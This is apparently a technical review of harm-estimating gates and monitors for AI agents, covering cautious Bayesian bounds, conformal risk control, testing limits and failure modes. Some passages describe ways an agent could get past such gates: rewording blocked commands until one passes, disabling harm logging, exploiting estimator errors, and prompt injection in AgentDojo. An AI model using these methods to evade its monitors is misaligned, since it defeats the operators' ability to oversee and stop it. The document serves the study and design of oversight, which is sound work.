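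If a single reward exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The most profitable arms were also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Episodes also ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the gate rejected every arm.

The experiment compared four gates over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. One used the posterior average, two used the bounds for independent and dependent data, and the fourth used the true harm probability, which a deployed gate would not have.

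With a small α, the gate for dependent data rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The gate for independent data was about as cautious as the gate for dependent data with a small α, though its assumptions did not hold here. Even the cheating gate had many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, since 25 steps at that risk would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

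These results give no reason to prefer the cautious theory to the average, but the setup favoured the average. The experimenters drew the hidden list from exactly the distribution that the agent used as its prior, and the computer could update all 1,024 weights exactly. A gate that guards against misplaced confidence has little to offer under those conditions. A more useful test would give the agent a wrong prior and see which gate's performance drops more.

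In a second, more worrying measurement, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pick arms at random, with no gate and no explosions, and checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. When α was large, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing for α above about 0.001. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall record came from the safer actions, where an overestimate matters least. Operators of such a gate should therefore measure separately how often it underestimates the harm of dangerous actions.

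### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior weight. Suppose the true harm probability is 0.05 but the list contains only 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. As independent trials accumulate, the weights concentrate on 0.01, which fits the data best as measured by relative entropy. The weight on 0.2 eventually falls below any α, after which the gate's risk estimate is at most 0.01, a fifth of the true value. More data make this worse because they rule out the only theory that overestimates the risk.

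The weights may never settle. In an example from the paper's appendix, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails to the same degree. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories of the world with partial ones, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to be correct about everything.

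The gate also requires computing the posterior, which is easy for 1,024 theories but infeasible to do exactly for an agent that operates real software. The proposed remedy is training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior weights. Finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating their weights, and the gate must then search that set for the most dangerous theory while the agent waits. An incomplete search can only lower the reported risk, so a shortage of computing time makes the gate more permissive unless the operator adds a margin.

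Faulty records of harm cause a subtler problem. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can separate them. If an agent disables the logging, the data start to favour the theory about records, which counts unrecorded damage as no harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the first such failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the gate can block the first attempt, but it may not be able to block the second.

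Finally, the agent must not learn to exploit the estimator's errors. The theorem covers every possible action, but only if the weights and harm probabilities are exact. If a neural network wrongly clears 1% of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, an agent that rewords a blocked command a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, developers cannot always predict a gate's performance from its scores on a fixed set of actions or from records of an agent without a gate. Ray also finds that calibration on harmless data does not by itself carry over to attacks. Developers therefore have to test the gate and the agent together, with the agent free to react to refusals.

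### Comparing an action with doing nothing

A later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describes a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate facts from reports, so "the Earth is flat" appears only as a named source's claim. Training does not reward the network for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from acquiring its own goals. Such goals would be dangerous in a system that decides what other systems may do. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the network as a "queryable" network of theories.

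The gate built on this predictor uses the predictor's single probability of harm instead of the most cautious theory's. That probability approximates the average over all theories (0.0038 for the three-theory belief). This is more practical because each decision requires only two probabilities and no search for a dangerous theory. Any extra caution has to come from the trigger.

The trigger uses the odds of harm, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The gate compares the odds if the system releases an answer with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of their ratio reaches a set limit. The paper mostly discusses answers, but it describes the same check for an agent's actions.

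Suppose the gate stops any action that at least doubles the odds of harm. If the action raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.0038, the odds rise by a factor of 3.8 and the gate returns stop. If it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.2028, the odds rise by less than 2% and the gate returns go. An expected-risk gate would treat the two cases alike, because the action adds 0.0028 to the probability of harm in both. A limit on the ratio is therefore stricter when the risk without the action is low than when it is high. It could even block an action that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a hundred million. When Bengio and colleagues define risk for a whole deployment, they avoid such cases by treating all probabilities below a chosen floor as equal to the floor, and a gate could do the same.

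Comparing with abstention works better in cases like the hospital's security patch, where refusing also carries a risk. If acting is safer than abstaining, the gate counts the increase in risk as zero and lets the action through. But the paper assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice, and says that other settings need a separate analysis and a safe default action. Agents can easily end up in such settings. An agent halfway through moving a database may have made stopping so dangerous that almost any next step looks acceptable by comparison, and the gate would have had to catch the problem before the move began.

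The 2026 design also sets a limit for the whole deployment. It compares the odds of harm over the full run of gated decisions with the odds if the system had abstained every time. This limit is necessary because small increases can compound. If 500 releases each raise the odds by 1%, well below the trigger for a single release, and the effects multiply, the total increase is about 145-fold.

The gate does not enforce this overall limit. Bengio and colleagues use the limit to define a dangerous predictor, and they assume that even the exact posterior would stay within it when used behind the gate. They suggest that an operator could divide the limit among the releases or keep a running risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

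The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the case depends on an argument that both are small. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and harming each one takes 100 wrongly approved replies. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

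Bengio and colleagues call this an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. The number is still misleading, because one blind spot could produce all 10,000 errors. A predictor that has seen little evidence about slow psychological harm might underestimate it in every conversation, even without a hidden goal. If the exact posterior has the same gap, the predictor is honest in the paper's sense. The theorem does not establish whether the data suffice to recognise a hazard. It also does not cover adversarial queries, so an agent that finds the estimator's errors remains a problem.

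Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, suggests a way to bring disagreement between theories back into this design. The predictor would report a range of harm probabilities, and the gate would use the upper end to choose between deploying, abstaining and deferring. A natural version returns "go" if the whole range is below the threshold, "stop" if the whole range is above it, and "escalate" if the threshold falls inside the range. If a developer is sure only that the average harm probability lies between 0.002 and 0.022, a threshold of 0.01 would send the action to a person.

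### Experiments with gates that predict harm

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero, the organisation Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, expects the predictor to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the predictor as still under construction. Other researchers have built gates that predict the consequences of an agent's actions without computing a posterior over theories. Their experiments do not test the bounds, but they show how good such predictions currently are.

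*DreamGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail that uses a small learned model to predict what an agent's actions lead to and accumulates weak signs of danger over many steps. The paper reports that on one benchmark the guardrail scored 96.3% for stepping in before the first hazardous action, better than the other guardrails tested. It also blocked unsafe actions by a GPT-5.1 agent without ruining performance on harmless tasks.

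*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from using general-purpose language models to make the predictions. In the strictest setting, a model predicted the consequences of each eligible action, and a gate sent risky actions back to the agent for revision. The paper compares this setting with no prediction, on computer tasks with safety policies and on simulated household tasks.

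| Agent's model | Safety score, computer tasks | Completion score, computer tasks | Household tasks confirmed as done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer on the computer tasks but only one safer on the household tasks by this measure. It also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the computer tasks and three times as many on the household tasks. When the agents received the predictions only as advice, two of the four became less safe on the computer tasks.

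The predictions had the same fault as the cautious estimates in the bandit experiment. Because most actions are safe, a model could be right about most actions and still miss many of the risky ones. Its risk forecasts were also much less accurate several steps ahead.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. An agent may thus become safer just because a warning interrupts it and makes it reconsider, whether or not the warning is accurate. An operator who sees fewer accidents after installing such a gate therefore cannot conclude that its risk estimates are good. To test them, the operator should compare the gate with one that gives scrambled warnings.

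## How much testing a gate needs and how risk adds up

Much of the evidence behind a gate's risk estimate comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. These tests put an upper bound on the probability of harm, but a looser one than many people assume. Most deployments also involve far more actions than the tests did.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an action has harm probability p and a developer runs n independent tests of it. All of them come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this probability is 5%, because at any higher p the tests would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

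n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The AdvBench safety benchmark has 520 prompts, and Kaur puts the exact limit after that many clean tests at 0.57%, or one in 174. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million independent clean tests. The rule also assumes that the developer tested one model and did not pick the cleanest of several.

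A gate also needs weights on the harm probabilities to average over them. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every harm probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the tests. After n clean tests, the average is 1/(n + 2) and the 95% quantile is again about 3/n. For 520 tests these are 0.0019 and 0.0057, so the quantile is three times the average. With a threshold of 0.005, the expected-risk rule returns go and the quantile rule returns stop. The expected-risk rule would have allowed the action after 198 clean tests and the quantile rule needs 597, while a worst-case rule that covers every harm probability would never allow it.

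The size of the gap depends on the prior. A developer who starts from the three-theory belief and sees 520 clean tests has practically ruled out the two worse theories. The average and the quantile are then both about 0.001. More testing can't bring either below 0.001, because that is the lowest risk under any of the three theories.

### Which harm rates a benchmark can certify

A limit of 0.57% is good enough for some harms but nearly useless for others. Kaur works out which harms it is good enough for by calculating how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a benchmark with no failures.

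| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 tests | Chance of passing 2,100 tests | Tests that cut this chance to 5% | Tests needed if a bad release is 100 times as costly as a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost 0 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts. Such sets are adequate for harms that happen about once in 100 attempts but far too small for harms that happen once in 10,000. The practical limit is 100,000 independent trials, which is too few for the bottom row of the table.

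The last column applies the expected-risk rule. Kaur supposes that the true rate is either the one in the first column or half of it, that the two are equally likely before testing, and that only the higher rate makes the model unsafe. The developer should then release the model only once clean tests have cut the odds of the higher rate to 1 in 100. This takes many tests because halving a small rate barely changes the chance of a clean record. If the alternative were a model that never does harm, about half as many tests would be enough.

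All these figures assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts are usually not independent, because writers produce many of them from the same templates. Suppose the prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and prefers to model the dependence directly, which gives about 1.2% in this example, still more than double the original limit.

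Skilled red-teaming can provide more evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The team has to know both success rates, though, and measuring the first requires a model known to have the flaw. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails. Each campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

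None of this helps if the tests differ from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still be a fair sample of what attackers try. Without an assumption linking test prompts to real use, a clean test record puts no limit on harm in deployment.

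### Harm over a whole deployment

If each of N independent actions has probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 actions with p = 0.001, this is 63%.

To keep the chance of any harm in N actions below 5%, p has to be below about 0.05/N. Under the rule of three, showing this takes about 60 clean tests per planned action. If we instead average over a uniform prior, the chance of at least one harm in the next N actions after n clean tests is N/(n + N + 1), so 19 tests per planned action are enough. With only one clean test per planned action, that chance is about one half. A developer whose model will answer a billion queries can't meet either standard by testing, so the release gate has to limit how much harm occurs rather than require that there be none.

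Under the three-theory belief, one unknown rate governs all 1,000 actions, so there is a 1% chance of about 200 harms even though the average rate is only 0.0038. The shared rate also lowers the chance of at least one harm to 67%, compared with 98% if the actions failed independently at that average rate. Linked failures therefore make it easier to meet a limit on the chance of any harm, but harder to rule out a disaster.

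### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three treats each test as a yes or no. But a language model can answer the same query differently each time, so testers can measure the probability that a query produces a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

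The method relies on extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample grows. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare queries with such scores are, and extends the line to rarer queries.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third each time queries become ten times rarer. This gives a forecast of about 0.002 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the most dangerous in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no harmful answers would still have good reason to expect one in deployment.

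Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on queries about how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. On average the forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them came within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 powers of ten on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake for a gate, so this difference matters more than the difference in average error. An operator who used the extreme-value forecasts would still need a wide safety margin.

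They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries, each answered once, would produce a particular harmful output. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the output, just as 1,000 actions that each have a 0.001 chance of doing harm will probably do harm at least once.

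In most of these experiments, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, because its probability is quick to compute. The test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source, so the forecasts cover growth in the number of queries but not attackers who change their queries after seeing how the model responds.

Measuring the probability of any harmful answer, however worded, takes more work. If that probability is 0.0001 for some query, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that 500 samples can be enough with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for this by giving each answer less weight the more the alteration raised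 its probability. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

Testing each query once appears to miss most of the risk. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked each one once. After 10,000 answers to each query, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries and Qwen to 64%.

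The wording of a query mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each query 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one query, Llama's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rephrasing. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

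They then used estimates for 30% of these rephrased queries to forecast the highest risk among the rest, and the forecasts were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rephrasings at random, so nearly every query in the second group was very similar to some in the first. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, a small sample can miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

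### Setting a gate to stay within a budget

Conformal risk control doesn't try to estimate a model's risk. It adjusts the gate until the average loss stays within a budget. Take a gate that lets an action through if its risk score is at most t. The operator has n calibration cases, which are earlier cases with known outcomes, and can work out what loss the gate would have allowed in each of them for any value of t. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and raising t never reduces it. For a budget α, the operator picks the highest t for which

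(1 + total loss in the n cases)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss in the next case is then at most α. The extra 1 stands for the largest loss the next case could cause. If the operator could see that case too, they could pick the highest t at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The extra 1 ensures that the t they actually choose is never higher than that one. If the next case is just like the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most their average.

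With 999 calibration cases and a budget of 1%, the gate may let through up to nine harms in those cases. With a budget of 0.1%, the smallest possible with 999 cases, it may let through none. A budget of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 cases. The rule of three requires three times as many because it gives a 95% upper limit on the risk, while the guarantee here is about the average.

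*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is over both the next case and the calibration data, as if the operator drew a new calibration set each time. In practice, an operator draws one set and keeps the resulting gate. Suppose many operators each use 999 cases and a 1% budget, with scores that vary smoothly and enough harmful proposals to use up the budget. About 46% of them will end up with a gate whose true harm rate is above 1%, and one in twenty with a rate above about 1.6%.

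A second condition is that a more permissive gate never reduces the loss. The hospital's security patch violates this condition, because letting the patch through can prevent a break-in. For such losses, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker bound that exceeds the budget by an amount of order √(ln m/n), where m is the number of thresholds the operator considers and n is the number of cases. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, the square root is 0.07, several times a budget of 1%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the original guarantee to stability, meaning that leaving a case out when choosing the threshold does not raise the loss in that case by much. An operator who can show that a particular gate is stable can still get a useful guarantee.

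The hardest condition to meet in practice is that future cases resemble the calibration cases. A model update, a new group of customers, or attackers who have learned what the gate lets through can each violate this condition.

### Average loss per case, or per case let through

This calculation counts an action that the gate stops as zero loss, so a gate can meet its budget by stopping nearly everything, even if the few actions it lets through are dangerous. Suppose a gate checks 1,000 actions and lets 100 through, and five of those do harm. The harm rate is 0.5% over all the actions but 5% over the ones it let through.

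*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives guarantees for two averages: the loss allowed over all cases and the loss over only the cases let through. For each new case, the method computes a number E from the case's risk score and the calibration data, so that E times the unknown loss is at most 1 on average. The gate returns go if E is at least 1/α. The loss is then at most α × E × loss, so the average loss the gate allows over all cases is at most α. To limit the average over the cases let through, the gate processes m cases as a batch and lets k of them through only if each has an E of at least m/(αk).

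The same construction can handle a shift in the mix of cases after calibration, as long as similar cases remain equally risky. The operator gives more weight to the calibration cases that are now more common. The guarantee is exact if the operator knows the right weights. Estimated weights make it approximate, and the approximation improves with more data.

Bai and Jin tested the method on choosing drug candidates, predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, and deciding which AI-written radiology reports to use. They had only 100 calibration cases for the reports. In all three applications, the average loss over 100 runs stayed close to the target or below it. In simulations, gates based on older statistical bounds also met the target but let far fewer cases through. Some of that difference arises because the older bounds are meant to hold for nearly every calibration set, not just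 on average. The simulations used targets of 5% to 50%, which may be acceptable when the loss is a useless drug candidate but are too high when a wrong decision could destroy a database.

### Budgets for whole episodes

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. A limit on harm per step can make this look less serious than it is. If every episode has 20 steps and the last one leaks data, the harm rate is 5% per step and 100% per episode.

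Yu and colleagues therefore apply conformal risk control to whole episodes. A ledger records whether any harm on a declared list happened before the gate stopped the agent. The operator replays recorded episodes at different thresholds, checks the ledger each time, and picks the highest threshold that fits the budget. Steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way, because the method compares only whole episodes.

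They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's sources is meant to redirect it. They recorded 984 episodes from each of two agents, one built on Qwen2.5-14B and the other on Qwen3-14B, and split them at random 200 times into equal halves for calibration and testing. Without a gate, 13.3% of the first agent's episodes and 22.5% of the second's involved harm. A gate with a 5% budget for harm per step kept harm to 2.7% of the first agent's steps, but 13.3% of its episodes still involved harm, the same as without a gate. With a 5% budget per episode, the share of episodes involving harm fell to 3.5% for the first agent and 4.1% for the second.

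The stricter budget took away most of the agents' usefulness. The first agent completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and about 17% with the 5% episode budget, and the gate stopped the second agent almost every time. This loss was due more to the quality of the risk score than to the calibration method, since a better score would have stopped fewer harmless episodes. G-CARB's scorer looks only at earlier steps connected to the proposed action, such as reading the certificate before the email. On AgentDojo, this did no better than showing the scorer the same number of randomly chosen steps. The connections mattered only in examples the researchers built to test them.

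With 492 calibration episodes, the smallest possible budget is 1 in 493, or about 0.2%. The ledger covers only the listed harms, and nobody has independently checked it for errors. It also counts a leaked phone number the same as an emptied bank account, so an operator who cares about severity would need graded losses or a CVaR limit.

### Changing the gate on a running agent

Replaying old episodes works for a gate that silently stops the agent, but not for one that refuses an action and lets the agent try something else, because the old records don't contain the agent's response to a refusal. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for operators who want to approve a change before deploying it.

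Recorded episodes fall into three groups. If the new gate would have allowed every action, the record already shows the outcome. If the new gate would have ended the episode, the operator counts the harm recorded up to that point and applies a value for the stop that was declared in advance. If the agent would have continued after a refusal, the operator restores a saved copy of the system from just before the refusal and reruns the agent from there.

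Zhao and colleagues tried this with a coding agent in a sandbox, using 7,200 recorded episodes and two proposed gates. A gate would pass if the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate was at most 0.25 and the 95% lower bound on its task success was at least 0.37.

| | Harm rate from records alone | With reruns | In live use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.288 | reject |
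| Gate 2 | 0.100 to 0.451 | 0.158 | 0.165 | approve |

The records alone were not enough to decide either case. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests. Once the records existed, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. Treating every refusal as a stop would have put Gate 1 at 0.2445 and led to its approval. In all four comparisons of this kind, two of them in other settings, live harm was slightly higher than the reruns predicted, by 0.001 to 0.008. That gap is small compared with a limit of 0.25 but would be far too large for a limit of 0.001.

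What operators record about each episode can matter as much as how many episodes they record. For a gate that stops the agent, 300 episodes were enough to certify a harm rate of at most 0.064 when the records showed the step at which harm occurred. When the records showed only whether harm occurred, the limit rose to 0.159, because nobody could tell whether the gate would have stopped the agent in time.

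Some changes make old records nearly useless. When the researchers replaced the agent's model, the new one reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, so the operator would have to test it from the beginning. Telling the agent about the gate also made it give up on tasks more often than the records predicted.

Separate tests of two agents can also mislead an operator who plans to use them together. In one experiment, a second agent took over the first one's unfinished work. The share of runs in which both agents broke the rules was four times the product of their separate rates.

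## What calibration failures in operations research, banking and engineering show

The rule of three assumes that a developer tested one model and then decided about it. Developers often test several and release the best one. Suppose ten candidate models all have a true harm rate of 1%, and the developer runs 300 independent tests on each. A given model gets through without a failure 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the chance that at least one of the ten does is

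1 − 0.951¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

For that model, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit just under 1%, which is below the true rate. The method should fail at most one time in twenty, but here it fails two times in five, even though every test was fair. On average, the best of the ten shows a harm rate of about 0.24%, a quarter of the true rate.

### Picking the cleanest of several

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when each estimate is right on average. The proof compares the chosen model with the one that is really safest. The chosen model's estimated harm is no higher than the safest model's, because the developer picked the lowest estimate, and its true harm is no lower. Its estimate therefore falls short of the truth by at least as much as the safest model's estimate does. Since the safest model's estimate is right on average,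 the chosen model's estimate is, on average, no higher than its true harm.

The error can be large. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the figure is 1.54. The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one then wins more often on merit, but the average overestimate is still 0.54 with three options spaced one standard deviation apart. The original article gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

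Correlated errors also weaken the curse. If the ten candidates are versions of one model that pass and fail the same tests, testing ten is like testing one, and the chance of a misleading clean record falls towards 4.9%.

The simplest remedy is to run fresh tests on the winner, which would produce three failures on average in this example. Another is to require about 530 clean tests per model instead of 300, which keeps the overall chance of a misleading record below 5%. Either way, the people who run the gate need to know how many candidates the developer tried, including the ones it dropped.

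Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief. Suppose experience with similar models carries as much weight as 300 earlier tests with three failures. After 300 clean tests, the average harm probability is 3/600, or 0.5%, and if the prior belief was sound, that figure needs no further correction for the number of candidates. An expected-risk gate therefore avoids the curse if it averages over well-judged weights, but not if it uses raw test frequencies.

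Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where those prior weights should come from. He suggests fixing a required level and choosing the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, relative to its typical error, and still meet that level. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 0.5%. Model A has an estimated rate of 0.1% with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, and model B has an estimated rate of 0.2% with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points. A's estimate can be wrong by 1.3 times its typical error and B's by 3 times, so the rule favours B despite its higher estimated rate. This avoids prior weights, but someone still has to judge the typical errors, and 300 clean tests don't reveal them.

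### Portfolios built on noise

Software that searches every possible combination of settings can exploit far more errors than a developer with ten candidates, who can exploit only ten. Investors had this problem when choosing portfolios. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance of average return and variance, given the true averages, variances and correlations. Michaud (1989) explained in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* why many professionals ignored the method. It tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and can do worse than putting the same amount into everything.

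*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets that each return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The right split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the portfolio formula recommends putting 635% of the money into the first asset and betting 535% against the second. The one-point error looks like a nearly riskless profit because the two assets move almost together.

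They then compared equal weighting with fourteen other portfolio methods on seven data sets of monthly returns. Each month they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months and recorded the next month's return. The table shows the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's method in three of the data sets. This ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

| Assets | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized in use | Equal weighting |
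|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| Country stock indices | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With perfect inputs, optimization would have at least doubled the ratio in two of these cases, but with estimated inputs it did worse than equal weighting. None of the fourteen methods consistently beat equal weighting, though most were designed to deal with estimation error. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that with 25 assets, the basic method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal weighting.

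Planning for the worst case did not help the investor either. One of the methods they discuss picks the best portfolio under the worst plausible average returns, which amounts to mixing Markowitz's portfolio with the one with the lowest variance. They did not report its results separately, reasoning that a mix must perform somewhere between its two parts. That reasoning is a little loose, since a mix can have a better Sharpe ratio than either part. The method with the best Sharpe ratios overall minimised variance and forbade bets against any asset. It ignored the estimated returns, which were the worst-measured input, and leaving them out helped more than modelling their errors.

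Others dispute how widely the result applies. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute optimization's poor results to the use of short samples of recent returns, which often imply implausible expectations. They find that optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the inputs come from longer records, even if those inputs are naive. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find large benefits for investors with a modest ability to forecast. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. More methods beat equal weighting than before, but none did so on every data set and measure. Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one data set, against 0.19 for equal weighting, and 0.06 against 0.22 on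 another.

So the inputs were inaccurate, and the rule greatly amplified their errors. The critics' evidence supports this, because better inputs fixed most of the problem. An AI developer who tunes dozens of gate settings on a few hundred recorded episodes faces the same problem as the investor. The equivalent of equal weighting might be a fixed list of forbidden commands, and a learned gate should have to outperform that list on episodes not used for tuning.

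### What caution loses

The obvious response to unreliable estimates is a margin of safety. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, studied how much performance such a margin gives up. Soyster's older approach assumed that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a budget Γ, the number of quantities that may take their worst values at once.

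Suppose an operator has to reserve staff time for repairing the damage from 100 tasks. Each task needs one hour on average, but could need anything from zero to two. Planning for the worst in every task means reserving 200 hours. With Γ = 30, the operator reserves 130. If the tasks are independent and equally likely to go over or under, the chance of running out is at most

exp(−Γ²/(2n)) = exp(−900/200) ≈ 1.1%,

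where n is the number of tasks. The operator has given up 70 hours of reserve for a risk of about 1%.

The budget needed for a fixed guarantee grows only with the square root of the number of tasks. A 1% guarantee needs a budget of about 30 for 100 tasks and about 300 for 10,000. With nine tasks or fewer, the formula gives a budget larger than the number of tasks, so the operator must plan for the worst in all of them. An action gate that handles many small matters can therefore get the guarantee while planning for the worst in only a small share of them, but a release gate that decides once cannot.

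The 1.1% figure also depends on the tasks being independent. If one hidden flaw drives all 100 tasks, so that they are equally likely to all need zero hours or all need two hours each, the formula still gives 1.1%, but the 130-hour reserve is too small half of the time.

### Why tuning on the average picks no caution

Someone also has to set the size of the margin. Gotoh and colleagues tried the two usual methods on a portfolio of ten US industries, using only 50 months of returns. Their parameter δ sets how much to distrust the estimated distribution, and δ = 0 means treating that distribution as correct.

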